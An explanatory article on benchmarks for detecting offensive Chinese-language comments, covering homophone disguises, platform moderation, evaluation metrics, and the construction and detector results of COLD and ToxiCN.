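# Benchmarks for detecting offensive Chinese language: real comments, generated disguises and reused datasets

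## The task, the platforms and the scores

Offensive language detection is the automatic labelling of text as offensive or inoffensive. The label is usually a yes or no, but it can be a finer category such as "attack on a group". Social media companies use detection because their users post more than human moderators can read. A simple detector flags any comment that contains an insult from a list, called a lexicon. Other detectors are classifiers, which are programs that researchers train on labelled examples, or large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which receives the comment inside a written instruction to answer 1 for offensive and 0 for inoffensive.

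Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are sets of comments whose correct labels are already known. An early one for Chinese is *COLD* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a collection of comments from the platforms Weibo and Zhihu. The paper also proposes using the collection to test how offensive language models' own writing is. Scores on any benchmark depend on the detector, the choice of comments and where the researchers drew the line between an insult and a blunt remark.

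### Offensive, toxic and hateful

Offensive language insults, demeans, threatens or attacks a person or group. "You're useless" is a mild example. Hate speech attacks people because of a group trait such as sex, race, region or sexual orientation, as in "People from that province are all cheats." Toxic language, the term preferred for the ToxiCN dataset, covers both.

Researchers do not keep to these distinctions. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace*, list thirteen terms that researchers frequently conflate, from "abusive" and "harmful" to "misogyny". They choose toxicity as the top-level concept but are inconsistent about it, calling offensive content narrower than toxic content and then giving harsh, reasoned criticism as an example of something offensive that need not be toxic. Guo, He and colleagues (2025),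 in *Lost in Pronunciation*, put "toxic" in the name of their dataset, PCR-ToxiCN, but call the task offensive language detection and instruct the models they test to count hate speech and extreme vulgarity as offensive.

Researchers label sarcasm by different rules. Xiao, Bouamor and Zaghouani (2024), in *Chinese Offensive Language Detection*, class it as offensive because its author means to hurt. Ren and colleagues class it as toxic only when it belittles a target. Their harmless example is a friend who praises your choice of film because it gave him the best nap of his life. Both rules depend on the writer's intention, which annotators often have to guess from one line of text. A detector that does well on one dataset can therefore score lower on another because the second team of annotators guessed differently.

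### Why Chinese is hard for a detector

Chinese writing puts no spaces between words, so software has to work out where each word begins and ends. A single character is poor evidence that a comment is offensive. Xiao and colleagues give the example of 干, which is an obscenity in some contexts and means "do" or "work" in others, so a filter that blocked it would also block people talking about their jobs. They also show that meaning can vary by region, citing a phrase that Cantonese speakers use to wish death on a whole family but that wishes the family wealth in a Mandarin context.

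Characters that sound alike cause even more trouble. Mandarin has only about 400 distinct syllables, ignoring tone, but several thousand characters in everyday use, so many characters share each syllable. Pinyin is the standard way to spell these sounds in Latin letters, with or without tone marks. Homophones are characters that sound the same, including tone, while near-homophones sound only roughly the same.

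Users can disguise an insult by replacing a character with one that sounds the same. Guo and colleagues quote a comment that changes 废物 (*fèiwù*, "worthless trash") to 沸物 ("boiling stuff"), using 沸 ("to boil"), which is also pronounced *fèi*. The comment compares someone to water that is still "boiling stuff" when it boils. A Chinese reader recognises the insult at once, but a filter that searches for 废物 misses it. Other substitutions are near-homophones. Writing the digit 4 (*sì*) for 死 (*sǐ*, "to die") keeps the syllable but changes the tone, and some users swap similar consonants such as *z* and *zh*. Guo and colleagues describe near-homophones as far more common than exact ones and harder for software to detect, since a lookup by exact sound will miss them.

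A disguised insult can rely on both missing word boundaries and loose sound matches. Another sentence in the same paper, 大厦避风了 (*dàshà bìfēng le*), contains no rude characters and means "the building is sheltered from the wind". If the tones of two syllables change and the word boundaries move, it becomes *dà shǎbī fēng le*, roughly "the big idiot has gone crazy".

An odd spelling does not prove abuse. People also write 李姐 ("Miss Li") for 理解 ("understand"), both pronounced *lǐjiě*, just as a joke. A detector that treated every substitution as hostile would flag many harmless jokes.

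These habits are as old as Chinese social media, according to a passage quoted in Language Log's *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction*. The grass mud horse is an imaginary alpaca whose name differs only in its tones from an obscene insult. Xiao and colleagues add that lexicons are partly to blame, because they become outdated as new expressions appear and encourage users to invent new disguises.

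### Four platforms and what they delete

Most of the comments in Chinese datasets come from a handful of sites. Weibo is a microblogging service where news and celebrity gossip spread fast, as do fan-group feuds and the doxxing of opponents. Baidu Tieba is a large set of forums, each devoted to one interest and run by its own moderators. Ren and colleagues describe its supervision as loose and its insults as open, and say that forums organise raids on one another. Zhihu is a question-and-answer site where, by their figures, 73% of users hold at least a bachelor's degree. Hostility there tends to be condescending and sarcastic. Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) carries lifestyle and shopping advice. Ren and colleagues report that 72% of its users are women and that most users are aged 18 to 35. Its typical abuse is veiled, and consists of remarks about looks or quarrels over gender and in-laws.

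Ren and colleagues rank thirteen platforms by the severity of their toxic comments. Tieba comes first, then Weibo and Xiaohongshu, with Zhihu twelfth. The ranking is their informed opinion, based on platform features, public governance reports and well-known cases rather than a count of comments.

Even a count would be skewed, because platforms delete much open abuse before researchers can collect it. Zhihu is the clearest case, since Ren and colleagues note that its community rules quickly restrain extreme vulgarity. Keyword filters catch well-known swearwords most easily, so a larger share of the remaining comments is veiled or disguised. Guo and colleagues found that users had often written the offensive comments in their RedNote dataset to get past moderation. A difference between a Zhihu corpus and a Tieba corpus therefore reflects both how users behave and how strictly each platform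 deletes comments, and the collected comments alone give no way to separate the two.

The filter also changes from year to year. Weibo announced its own campaign against homophones and "misspelt" words in July 2022 and promised to refine its keyword model, as Qu reported in *Weibo vows to regulate homonyms, ‘misspelt’ words*. Since 2024 the state has taken up the subject:

- In October 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the Ministry of Education opened a campaign against distorting the sound, form and meaning of characters. Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation* reproduces the notice. It concentrated on trending lists, home pages and recommended content. According to China Digital Times, a site that follows Chinese censorship, it covered homophones and variant characters.
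- A revised language law took effect on 1 January 2026 and obliges online publications, games among them, to use standard Chinese as their basic form of expression, as the government's own site gov.cn reports.
- In June 2026 the regulator began a three-month campaign on account names, avatars and profiles. The notice, in The Beijing News' *中央网信办：即日起，开展为期3个月的“清朗·整治账号名称信息乱象”专项行动* (2026), explicitly lists homophones, veiled words and emoji as means of mocking or insulting others.
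- A four-month campaign to protect minors followed in July 2026. Its targets include suggestive emoji and coded slang under videos of minors, and paid services that insult people on a customer's behalf, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办部署开展“清朗·未成年人网络保护”专项行动* (2026).

In a separate campaign against the misuse of AI, the Beijing authorities told platforms to upgrade their review systems to catch new variants of banned material. The regulator reported more than 5.61 million removals, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), but that total covers things like faked videos and impersonation, so we can learn little from it about disguised insults.

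The pressure on disguised language is therefore real, though the two campaigns that deal most directly with homophones and altered characters focused mainly on front pages and account names rather than ordinary comment threads. According to the newsletter of the organisation Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2024), users complained in 2024 that censors and platforms had blocked so many words that people had no choice but to write in homophones and variant characters. If they are right, filtering affects how people write new comments as well as which comments survive, and a corpus from 2021 may differ from one from 2026 for that reason alone.

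### Reading the scores

Suppose a benchmark holds 100 comments, and annotators have labelled 40 of them offensive. A detector flags 30 comments. The counts fall into a confusion table:

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Inoffensive | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are offensive, here 24 of 30, or 0.80. Recall, which some papers call the detection rate, is the share of offensive comments that the detector flags, here 24 of 40, or 0.60. When precision is low, users lose inoffensive comments, while low recall leaves abuse up. A cautious detector can have high precision and still miss most offensive comments.

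F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or twice their product divided by their sum. Here that is 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / 1.40, or 0.69. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure. With a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1, F1 is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55.

Precision, recall and F1 can also be calculated for the inoffensive class. The detector lets 70 comments pass, and 54 of them are inoffensive, so precision is 0.77. There are 60 inoffensive comments in total, so recall is 0.90 (54 of 60), and F1 is 0.83. Macro F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, here 0.76. Accuracy, the share of all comments classified correctly, is 0.78. The same detector on the same comments therefore scores 0.69 on offensive-class F1, 0.76 on macro F1 and 0.78 on accuracy, so one paper's offensive-class F1 is not comparable with another's macro F1.

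A useless detector that flags all 100 comments has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.40, for an F1 of 0.57, not far below the 0.69 of the detector in the table. Its macro F1 is only 0.29 because it gets every inoffensive comment wrong. The 0.57 would change if the set had a different share of offensive comments, and the precision of a real detector would also change where abuse is rarer.

All of these scores treat the annotators' labels as correct. Fleiss' kappa is the usual measure of the labels' reliability, and it measures agreement among annotators after correcting for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

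The same table can show agreement between two annotators if the detector's columns now stand for the second annotator. The two agree on 24 + 54 = 78 comments, so observed agreement is 0.78. Of their 200 labels, 70 (35%) were "offensive". Two people labelling at random at that rate would agree with probability 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or 0.52, which is much less impressive than 78% agreement sounds. With three annotators, observed agreement is the share of pairs that agree on each comment (all of them if the vote is unanimous, a third if it splits two to one), averaged over the comments. The rest of the calculation is the same.

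Guo and colleagues' three annotators, all native speakers, reached a kappa of 0.815. If they called about half the comments offensive, any two of them agreed on roughly 91 comments in 100. This high agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, but they may still have misread a joke in the same way.

### Three ways to build a dataset

Researchers get labelled comments in three ways. A real-user corpus consists of comments that people posted and researchers selected and labelled. One example is PCR-ToxiCN, which has 500 comments from RedNote, all containing sound-based substitutions, half of them offensive and half harmless. A pipeline-generated dataset consists of texts that a program or language model produced or altered. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents one called CNTP. A derived dataset relabels or alters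 the texts of an earlier one. For example, STATE ToxiCN takes comments from ToxiCN and marks the passages that contain the attack and the people they target.

The categories overlap. CNTP's makers started from ToxiCN, according to Guo and colleagues, so it is derived as well as generated.

Guo and colleagues built their dataset by hand because, they argue, a program that swaps characters by matching toneless pinyin makes simple, predictable substitutions and misses inventive ones that depend on context. That seems right. The boiling-water comment works because someone thought of water, and a substitution rule would have produced 沸物 without the joke around it. But with generated disguises, a researcher has both the plain and disguised forms of each comment, so a fall in the score between them measures the effect of the disguise. Comments collected from RedNote come without a plain version.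 Hand collection is also slow, and Guo and colleagues concede that it kept their dataset small.

Derived datasets take little work to build, and they let researchers compare new labels with old ones on identical text. They also inherit the original collection's platforms, search words, and gaps where comments had already been deleted. Such reuse is common, and at least six entries in Ren and colleagues' table of Chinese datasets reuse comments from COLD or ToxiCN, which came out in 2022 and 2023. Several apparently independent benchmarks therefore test detectors on the same few thousand people's comments, written before the campaigns of 2024 and 2026.

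## COLD: Weibo and Zhihu comments labelled with a classifier's help

Many of these reused comments come from COLD, a set of 37,480 comments that a team from Tsinghua University, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei presented in *COLD*. Most earlier datasets of labelled Chinese comments covered one narrow kind of language or came from Taiwan.

### Earlier datasets

A laboratory at National Taiwan Ocean University built two datasets. *TOCP* (Yang and Lin, 2020) collects swearing from PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board, and from live chat on Twitch, a video game streaming site. *TOCAB* (NTOU NLP Lab) covers abuse in general, using the comments under 1,000 PTT posts. *Categorizing Offensive Language in Social Networks* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2020) introduced COLA, which sorts comments from Weibo and YouTube into neutral, insulting, antisocial and illegal. *SWSR* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues,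 2021) labels sexism on Weibo. *Towards Identifying Social Bias in Dialog Systems* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2022) examines pairs of questions and replies from Zhihu for prejudice. Its dataset, CDial-Bias, came out in the same year as COLD and has the same two lead authors.

| Dataset | Source | Scope | Size | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOCP | PTT, Twitch | Profanity | 16,450 sentences | 87% profane |
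| TOCAB | PTT | Abuse, in six classes | 121,344 sentences | 15% abusive |
| COLA | Weibo, YouTube | Insulting, antisocial and illegal language | 18,707 comments | 54% offensive |
| SWSR | Weibo | Sexism | 8,969 comments | 34.5% sexist |
| CDial-Bias | Zhihu | Prejudice about race, gender, region and occupation | 28,343 question-reply pairs | 26% biased |
| COLD | Weibo, Zhihu | Offensive language about race, gender and region | 37,480 comments | 48% offensive |

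The class balance depends mostly on how each team collected its sentences. Yang and Lin collected about two million sentences, found a profane keyword in 54,887 of them, and had students annotate 16,450 of those. Of the annotated sentences, 13% contained no swearing. The keyword 幹, for example, the traditional form of the ambiguous 干, also occurs in the word for a tree trunk. TOCAB appears to include all the comments under each post, which would explain why only 15% of its sentences are abusive, by Xiao and colleagues' count.

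*COLD* describes its dataset as the first public one for offensive language in Chinese. Tang and colleagues had already called COLA publicly available, but *COLD* lists it as not yet available at the time of writing. *COLD* also omits TOCAB from its list of earlier work, so its claim is safest if limited to mainland platforms.

### Finding the comments

The team found few offensive comments in the data it first gathered from Weibo and Zhihu, and attributed this to the platforms' moderation. Annotators labelling a random sample would have spent most of their time on harmless comments, so the team collected comments in two ways.

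The COLD team first searched with a list of keywords about race, gender and region. A few of the keywords are slurs, and others are phrases such as 地域歧视 ("regional discrimination"), but most are ordinary words for people and places, including "black person", "Indian", "wife", "mum", "female driver" and the names of nearly all the provinces. The team also picked widely discussed sub-topics on Zhihu and collected the follow-up comments, whether or not they contained the keywords.

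They then cleaned the text, keeping comments of 5 to 200 tokens (the characters or short pieces of text that a language model reads) and removing duplicates, usernames, web addresses and emoji. As a result, COLD cannot test whether a detector recognises an insult in which an emoji stands for a word. If the original collection included any such comments, the annotators saw them without the emoji.

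About 10% of the finished dataset, 3,854 comments, contains none of the keywords, and 39% of these comments are offensive. The share is 57% for comments with only gender keywords, 49% for those with only race keywords and 42% for those with only region keywords. Comments that mention a group are therefore more likely to be offensive, but a mention is a weak clue on its own.

### Labelling with a classifier in the loop

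The training data, including a portion that developers hold back to tune their models, comes to 32,157 comments. Labelling all of them by hand would have been slow, so the team used a classifier to label comments and had people check samples of its work. The classifier was a Chinese version of BERT, a language model from Google that researchers can adapt to a task by training it further on labelled examples. The procedure ran as follows:

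1. Annotators label 500 comments as offensive or inoffensive, and the team trains the classifier on them.
2. The classifier gives each comment in an unlabelled batch a score, which is its estimate of the probability that the comment is offensive.
3. The team ranks the comments by score and divides them into bins.
4. An annotator labels about 10% of each bin by hand.
5. If the classifier's labels are correct for at least 90% of that sample, the whole bin goes into the training set with the classifier's labels. If not, the annotator relabels the whole bin.
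6. The team trains the classifier again on the larger set and returns to step 2.

The team went through six rounds of labelling. In the first, the classifier was only 58% accurate. Most of its scores fell between 0.2 and 0.5, and it labelled almost every comment inoffensive. The team therefore had annotators label comments from that uncertain range to improve the classifier. Its performance settled after the third round, and the team began to take more comments with high scores, where its labels were increasingly reliable.

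A pseudo-label is a label assigned by a model instead of a person. Suppose a bin holds 1,000 comments and the annotator checks 100 of them. The classifier has labelled 92 correctly, so the bin passes the 90% threshold. The annotator corrects the 8 errors, but if the other 900 comments are like the sample, about 72 wrong labels stay uncorrected. A bin with only 87% of its labels correct would also pass by chance nearly one time in four.

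If every bin had passed with exactly 90% of its labels correct, about 2,900 of the 32,157 labels would be wrong. The actual number is probably lower, because people relabelled the bins that failed. The team do not say how many bins failed, but they acknowledge that unchecked data adds noise and invite other researchers to relabel the training set if they need to.

In a bin of high-scoring comments, the mislabelled ones are harmless comments that the classifier scored as offensive. In the next round the classifier trains on them as examples of offensive language, which can reinforce the mistake. Random errors would tend to cancel out over thousands of comments, but these all bias the classifier towards labelling harmless comments as offensive.

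The same problem affects anyone who tunes a new detector on COLD. According to *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026), the standard split has 25,726 comments for training and 6,431 for validation. Developers use the validation comments to choose between versions of a model, but these comments were labelled by the same procedure, so a developer may choose the version that best reproduces the old classifier's mistakes.

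### The test set

The team used the classifier's scores to choose the 5,323 test comments, taking some from each of several score ranges, but labelled them entirely by hand. Three people judged each comment, and the majority decided its label. The 17 annotators, nine men and eight women, came from various parts of China, including Henan and the Northeast, whose people are often targets of regional insults.

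The annotators first decided whether a comment contained a targeted offence against a person or group. If it did, they chose between "attack individual" and "attack group". If it did not, they chose between "anti-bias", for comments that oppose prejudice or describe it neutrally, and "other non-offensive".

Fleiss' kappa was 0.819 for the two main classes, about the same as for PCR-ToxiCN, and 0.757 for all four. Given the class balance, a kappa of 0.757 means that two annotators chose the same class for about 85 comments in 100, which is good agreement, especially for a task that includes veiled insults.

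More of COLD's test comments would count as offensive under the rule used for CDial-Bias than under the majority rule. Zhou and colleagues marked a CDial-Bias reply as biased if even one of its three or more annotators thought so, because they did not want to miss anything that might hurt a group.

Of the 2,107 offensive comments in the test set, 1,819 (86%) attack a group, and 288 attack an individual with a personal insult such as "you're useless". Despite its name, COLD therefore mostly tests whether a detector can recognise hate speech.

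### The detector's results

The team trained a BERT model, COLDetector, on their training set and compared it with five alternatives. The first guessed at random, and the second flagged any comment containing a word from a public list of 14,000 sensitive words. The third was BERT without further training, which filled in "yes" or "no" after a question about whether the comment was offensive. The fourth was BERT trained on 59,000 English comments that the team machine-translated into Chinese. The fifth was Baidu Text Censor, a commercial filter for pornography, violence, terrorism, politically sensitive material and abuse.

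| Detector | Accuracy | Precision (offensive) | Recall (offensive) | F1 (offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Word list | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| BERT, question only | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| BERT, translated English data | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Baidu Text Censor | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| COLDetector | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

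COLDetector is 18 points more accurate than Baidu's filter, which came second. However, a program that never flagged anything would be 60.4% accurate, because that share of the test comments is inoffensive. Baidu's filter is the only alternative that beats this, and only by about three points.

Baidu's filter responds mainly to rude words. It flagged a comment that swore in admiration of a black man, and it missed nearly four in five attacks on groups, many of which presumably contain no swearing. COLDetector also had the advantage of training on comments that the same team had found with the same searches and judged by the same definition as the test comments. The 18-point gap therefore reflects how much that training helps on comments like COLD's, not which detector would do better on the other material that Baidu designed its filter to catch.

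The word list did badly because sensitive words appear in all sorts of comments. The word for "rape", for instance, occurs both in smears against black people and in a remark about how hard it is to establish rape within marriage.

The experiment with translated comments suggests that datasets differ in what they count as offensive. A model trained on translated comments scored 91% on other translated comments but only 60% on COLD. A model trained on both datasets scored 81% on COLD, no better than one trained on COLD alone, and only 69% on the translated comments. The team blame cultural differences and translation errors. Those probably explain much of the gap, but they do not explain why adding Chinese data made accuracy on the translated comments so much lower. A more likely reason is that the two groups of annotators disagreed about what counts as offensive, so one model could not match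 both sets of labels.

Later gains on COLD have been small. The best result that Xiao and colleagues list is an accuracy of 82.5%, from a multilingual model trained on COLD and a Korean dataset. Comparisons with "the COLD detector" need some care, because the official *COLD* repository provides a version that uses RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, while the published 81% is for the BERT model.

### Anti-bias comments

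The overall accuracy hides a large difference between the four classes:

| Class | Comments | COLDetector accuracy | Baidu accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack individual | 288 | 79.51% | 28.47% |
| Attack group | 1,819 | 85.49% | 21.39% |
| Anti-bias | 668 | 38.32% | 83.08% |
| Other non-offensive | 2,548 | 89.29% | 91.48% |
| All | 5,323 | 81.06% | 63.07% |

(The running text of *COLD* gives 81.06% for "other non-offensive" as well, but this is a slip. The results for the four classes add up to the overall figure only with 89.29%.)

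COLDetector wrongly flags 412 of the 668 anti-bias comments as offensive. It wrongly flags only 273 of the other inoffensive comments, although there are almost four times as many. So 60% of its false alarms come from anti-bias comments, which make up one eighth of the test set. Without them, the detector's precision would rise from 0.72 to 0.87, and its accuracy from 81% to 87%.

Baidu's filter flags only about 15% of the whole test set and lets through most comments of every kind, so its 83% on this class does not mean that it is better at judging these comments.

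The team found that many of the misread comments acknowledge a prejudice and then reject it. In one, the writer concedes that women often face discrimination at work and adds that this is wrong. The detector seems to react to the first half. The annotation guide has an example of the reverse, in which the writer claims to oppose racism and then expresses disgust at black people. In both cases, a detector has to identify which half of the comment gives the writer's opinion.

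The way the team labelled the training data may have made this worse. If an early classifier gave high scores to comments that discussed discrimination, a bin could contain dozens of anti-bias comments labelled "offensive" and still pass the 90% check. This is hard to verify because the training files mark comments only as safe or offensive, so someone would have to reread the data to count the anti-bias comments.

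CDial-Bias also has an anti-bias class, and classifiers do poorly on it too. Zhou and colleagues report a best F1 of 0.35 for the class, but only 454 of their 28,343 replies belong to it, so their models had few examples to learn from.

A filter with this weakness would delete comments that defend the targets of abuse. In one anti-bias example from COLD's guide, a person from Henan says that the people there are kind and honest.

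The weakness also affects COLD's second use, as a test of language models. The team gave comments from the dataset to Chinese models as prompts and used COLDetector to count offensive replies. It flagged 32% of the replies from CPM-Generate and 11% of those from EVA. Anti-bias prompts produced a surprisingly high share of flagged replies. The team also prompted CPM-Generate with "I hate" followed by the name of a group, and the detector flagged 76% of the resulting texts, compared with 75% for "I don't hate".

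These figures cannot show whether the model ignored the word "don't" or the detector misjudged the model's replies. When people judged the replies to 100 prompts, their overall rates of offensive replies were close to the detector's for CPM-Generate (31%) and EVA (11%), but not for CDialGPT-Large (20% by hand and 13% by detector). The paper reports no separate human-judged figure for anti-bias prompts. Some of the flagged replies to those prompts may have continued a reasonable discussion of discrimination.

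### What keyword search misses

Researchers who collect comments by searching for slurs get many in which a slur marks the offence, so a detector can score well by learning the slurs. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), a paper on misleading keywords and implicit abuse, recommends searching for words that are not offensive in themselves or sampling from whole communities such as forums. It also cautions that the problem comes partly from abusive language itself, so no sampling method will remove it completely.

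COLD does fairly well by this standard, since most of its keywords are ordinary group names. But searching for group names misses insults that mention no group, such as remarks about a stranger's looks or quarrels between gamers. It also misses comments that disguise the group's name. The COLD list includes one disguise, 女拳 ("women's fist"), a mocking homophone of 女权 ("feminism"), because the team already knew it.

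The comments from Zhihu sub-topics partly address this. By the team's counts, 1,506 of the 3,854 comments without a keyword are offensive, so the dataset contains offensive comments that a keyword search would have missed. But these comments come from discussions related to the same three subjects, and the team describe collecting comments this way only for Zhihu. They also do not report COLDetector's accuracy on the comments without keywords, which would have shown how much it relies on the names.

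Jiang and colleagues used a similar method for SWSR. They searched Weibo for posts using seven keywords, such as "feminism" and "sexual harassment", and collected the comments underneath, whether or not those contained a keyword. The search still shaped the dataset because it determined the subjects under discussion, and the word for "feminism" appears in 30% of the comments.

Xiao and colleagues criticise COLD for covering only three topics and warn that it will become outdated as slang changes. Ren and colleagues add that a detector trained mainly on Weibo and Zhihu may work well on those two sites but worse elsewhere. Researchers have since tested this by running COLD-trained detectors on other platforms. HED-COLD extends the data with homophones, and AugCOLD adds large amounts of generated text.

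COLD also presents each comment on its own, which its paper lists as a limitation. Results from CDial-Bias suggest that the missing context matters. In that dataset, 39% of the replies make sense only together with the question. A classifier that saw both question and reply had a weighted F1 (an average that gives larger classes more weight) of 0.56 on those replies and 0.68 on the rest.

Human annotators also need context. One SWSR annotator read a comment saying that "their" brains were smooth enough to skate on, and marked it as not sexist because it did not mention women. The post above it showed that "they" were women, and the annotators changed the label.

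## ToxiCN and STATE ToxiCN: one set of forum comments, labelled twice

ToxiCN's annotators had no surrounding posts to consult either. In *Facilitating Fine-grained Detection of Chinese Toxic Language* (2023), Lu, Xu and colleagues at Dalian University of Technology collected only the comments, for intellectual property reasons. They objected that earlier datasets, including COLD, mixed hate speech with ordinary swearing and neglected indirect hostility. In 2025, members of the same laboratory relabelled about two thirds of the comments in more detail to create STATE ToxiCN.

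### Searching Zhihu and Tieba

Like the COLD team, the Dalian team expected platform filters to have removed much of the abuse, so they searched where quarrels were likely. They chose four topics (gender, race, region and LGBTQ people) and a list of keywords for each, 33 in all. None of the keywords is a slur. The region list includes "Shanghai", "southerners" and "regional discrimination", and the gender list includes "feminism" and "housewife".

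The search produced 15,442 comments. The team removed duplicates, advertisements and fragments too short to mean anything, which left 12,011 comments by 5,385 users, posted between June 2021 and November 2022. They kept the emoji because emoji can carry emotion, whereas COLD's team had deleted them.

They also tried to collect comments from Weibo but gave up because its filter let through too few on topics such as race and LGBTQ people, and they feared the collection would be unbalanced. The dataset therefore contains nothing from Weibo, which Ren and colleagues rank second for the severity of its toxic comments.

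### Four layers of labels

Annotators first decided whether each comment was toxic. They then labelled each toxic comment as either hate speech or general offensive language, meaning an insult or swearing that attacks no social group. For hate speech, they also recorded which groups it attacked and whether it expressed the hate explicitly, implicitly or by reporting it. A sarcastic remark about a "fairy", for instance, counts as implicit hate speech against women, because 小仙女 ("little fairy") has become a mocking name for women whom the writer considers selfish or shrewish.

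| Label | Example | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | "He has posted before that he is gay." | 5,550 |
| General offensive | "What the fuck! I can't believe we lost!" | 816 |
| Hate, explicit | The writer feels sick at the sight of black people. | 2,737 |
| Hate, implicit | "Keep your nose out of the fairy's business." | 1,995 |
| Hate, reporting | "My friend said Henan people often steal manhole covers." | 913 |

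The second example attacks nobody. COLD's annotators, who looked for a targeted offence, would probably have called it inoffensive.

ToxiCN's reporting class covers comments that only record or condemn discrimination and whose writers express no prejudice themselves. ToxiCN still counts them as hate speech, and so as toxic, although COLD's annotators would have put many of them under "anti-bias". The class is hard to apply because a writer's intent can be unclear. In the manhole example, the writer may be complaining about the friend or spreading the rumour. Reporting makes up 14% of ToxiCN's toxic comments and nearly half of those that concern a region.

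Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.62 on whether a comment was toxic, 0.75 on whether it was general offence or hate, 0.65 on the target group and 0.68 on the type of expression. The first figure matters most, because the other labels depend on whether a comment is toxic. With 53.8% of the comments toxic, a kappa of 0.62 means that two annotators agreed on about 81 comments in 100, compared with about 91 for COLD. If three people judged every comment, roughly 28 in 100 split two to one. Lu and colleagues trace most of this disagreement to implicit hate, which some annotators thought too mild to count as toxic.

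The kappas are higher for the later questions partly because of the annotation procedure. When a minority of annotators got an earlier answer wrong, the team discarded their later answers, brought in new annotators and recalculated the agreement. Disagreement about whether a comment was toxic therefore did not lower the kappa for which group it attacked.

### Pseudo-labels from a list of insults

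To save work, the team first labelled the comments with a lexicon:

1. They merged two existing lists, HateBase, an international database of hate terms, and SexHateLex, the sexism lexicon that Jiang and colleagues had built alongside SWSR.
2. They gave a "toxic" pseudo-label to every comment that contained a listed word.
3. They looked through these comments for swearwords missing from the list, added them and searched again.
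4. After several rounds, they gave the remaining comments a "non-toxic" pseudo-label.

Nine human annotators, all trained in linguistics, then labelled the comments, with at least three per comment and the majority deciding. Most comments with a toxic pseudo-label went straight into the general offensive or explicit classes. For comments with a non-toxic pseudo-label, the annotators started at the first question, and they added any veiled insults they found to the lexicon, which grew to 1,032 terms.

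The team counted how well the list separated the comments at each stage, taking the final human labels as correct:

| List | Comments with a listed word | Of these, toxic | Toxic comments missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pseudo-labelling | 3,474 | 3,166 | 3,295 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Final lexicon | 5,493 | 4,331 | 2,130 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

(The paper prints 5,439 for the second total, but its own breakdown adds up to 5,493.)

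The annotators overturned 308 toxic pseudo-labels and 3,295 non-toxic ones. The first list caught only half of the toxic comments, and those it missed contained no familiar swearword. Adding the veiled terms raised recall to 0.67 but also flagged many more harmless comments. These figures overstate the lexicon's performance, because the team took many of its terms from the same comments.

Some of the listed insults disguise the form of a word. 默 ("silence") consists of the characters for "black" and "dog", and racists use it for black people. 南满 ("South Manchu") stands for 南蛮 ("southern barbarians"), which sounds nearly the same. Other terms are ordinary words used with a different meaning, like "fairy", or allusions, like the name Kalergi, which refers to a racist conspiracy theory. A program could in principle recover the disguised words, but it would need background knowledge to understand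 the allusions.

The lexicon also lists *txl*, the initials of 同性恋 (*tóngxìngliàn*, "homosexual"), as an insult. The non-toxic example in the table of labels, "He has posted before that he is gay", contains this abbreviation, and every model the team tested wrongly flagged the comment. In all, 1,162 non-toxic comments contain a listed term, so filtering by the lexicon would delete about one harmless comment for every four toxic ones.

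### Does the mixture reflect the platforms?

Only 6.8% of the comments in ToxiCN are general offensive language. The team left this imbalance alone, arguing that the distribution "reflects the true situation of the platforms", but their collection method gives little support to that claim.

All 33 keywords concern group identity or discrimination, so the search, like COLD's, will have missed most insults that mention no group. Hate speech makes up 87% of ToxiCN's toxic comments, and group attacks make up almost the same share of the offensive comments in COLD's test set. The two teams searched partly different sites and defined their labels differently, so the similarity probably comes from their similar search methods.

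The overall share of 53.8% cannot be the platforms' either. The team narrowed the search precisely because toxic posts are rare there.

Filtering distorts the mixture further. The team found hardly any attacks on disabled people, because the platforms remove them, and acknowledges in an appendix that the taxonomy depends on what the filters let through. In *ToxiCN Family*, a web page about the datasets that he last updated in May 2026, Lu writes more cautiously that the collections reflect their sources' users and moderation policies. That is more accurate, but it leaves out the researchers' choice of keywords.

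Comparing the two sites is more informative, since the team describes using one set of topics and keywords for both. On Zhihu, 57% of the toxic comments are implicit or reporting, compared with 33% on Tieba, and 774 of the 913 reporting comments come from Zhihu. This fits Ren and colleagues' account of the two sites, though Zhihu's stricter moderation may explain some of the difference.

### How detectors do on ToxiCN

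Lu and colleagues trained several models on 80% of the comments and tested them on the rest. RoBERTa reached a weighted F1 of 80.3 (out of 100) for deciding whether a comment was toxic, 77.3 for telling general offence from hate, 72.6 for identifying the target group and 55.8 for classifying the type of expression. The team picked the best version of each model by its test-set results, so all these scores are slightly too high.

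Baidu's commercial filter was 53.0% accurate on the whole of ToxiCN. A program that called every comment toxic would have been 53.8% accurate.

Models were about ten points less accurate on implicit hate than on explicit hate. They were also about five points less accurate on implicit hate than on reporting, even though the training data contained twice as many implicit examples. The team attributes this to phrases such as "he said" in reporting comments, which give the models a cue. If so, the models have learned to treat mentions of someone else's remark as a sign of toxicity.

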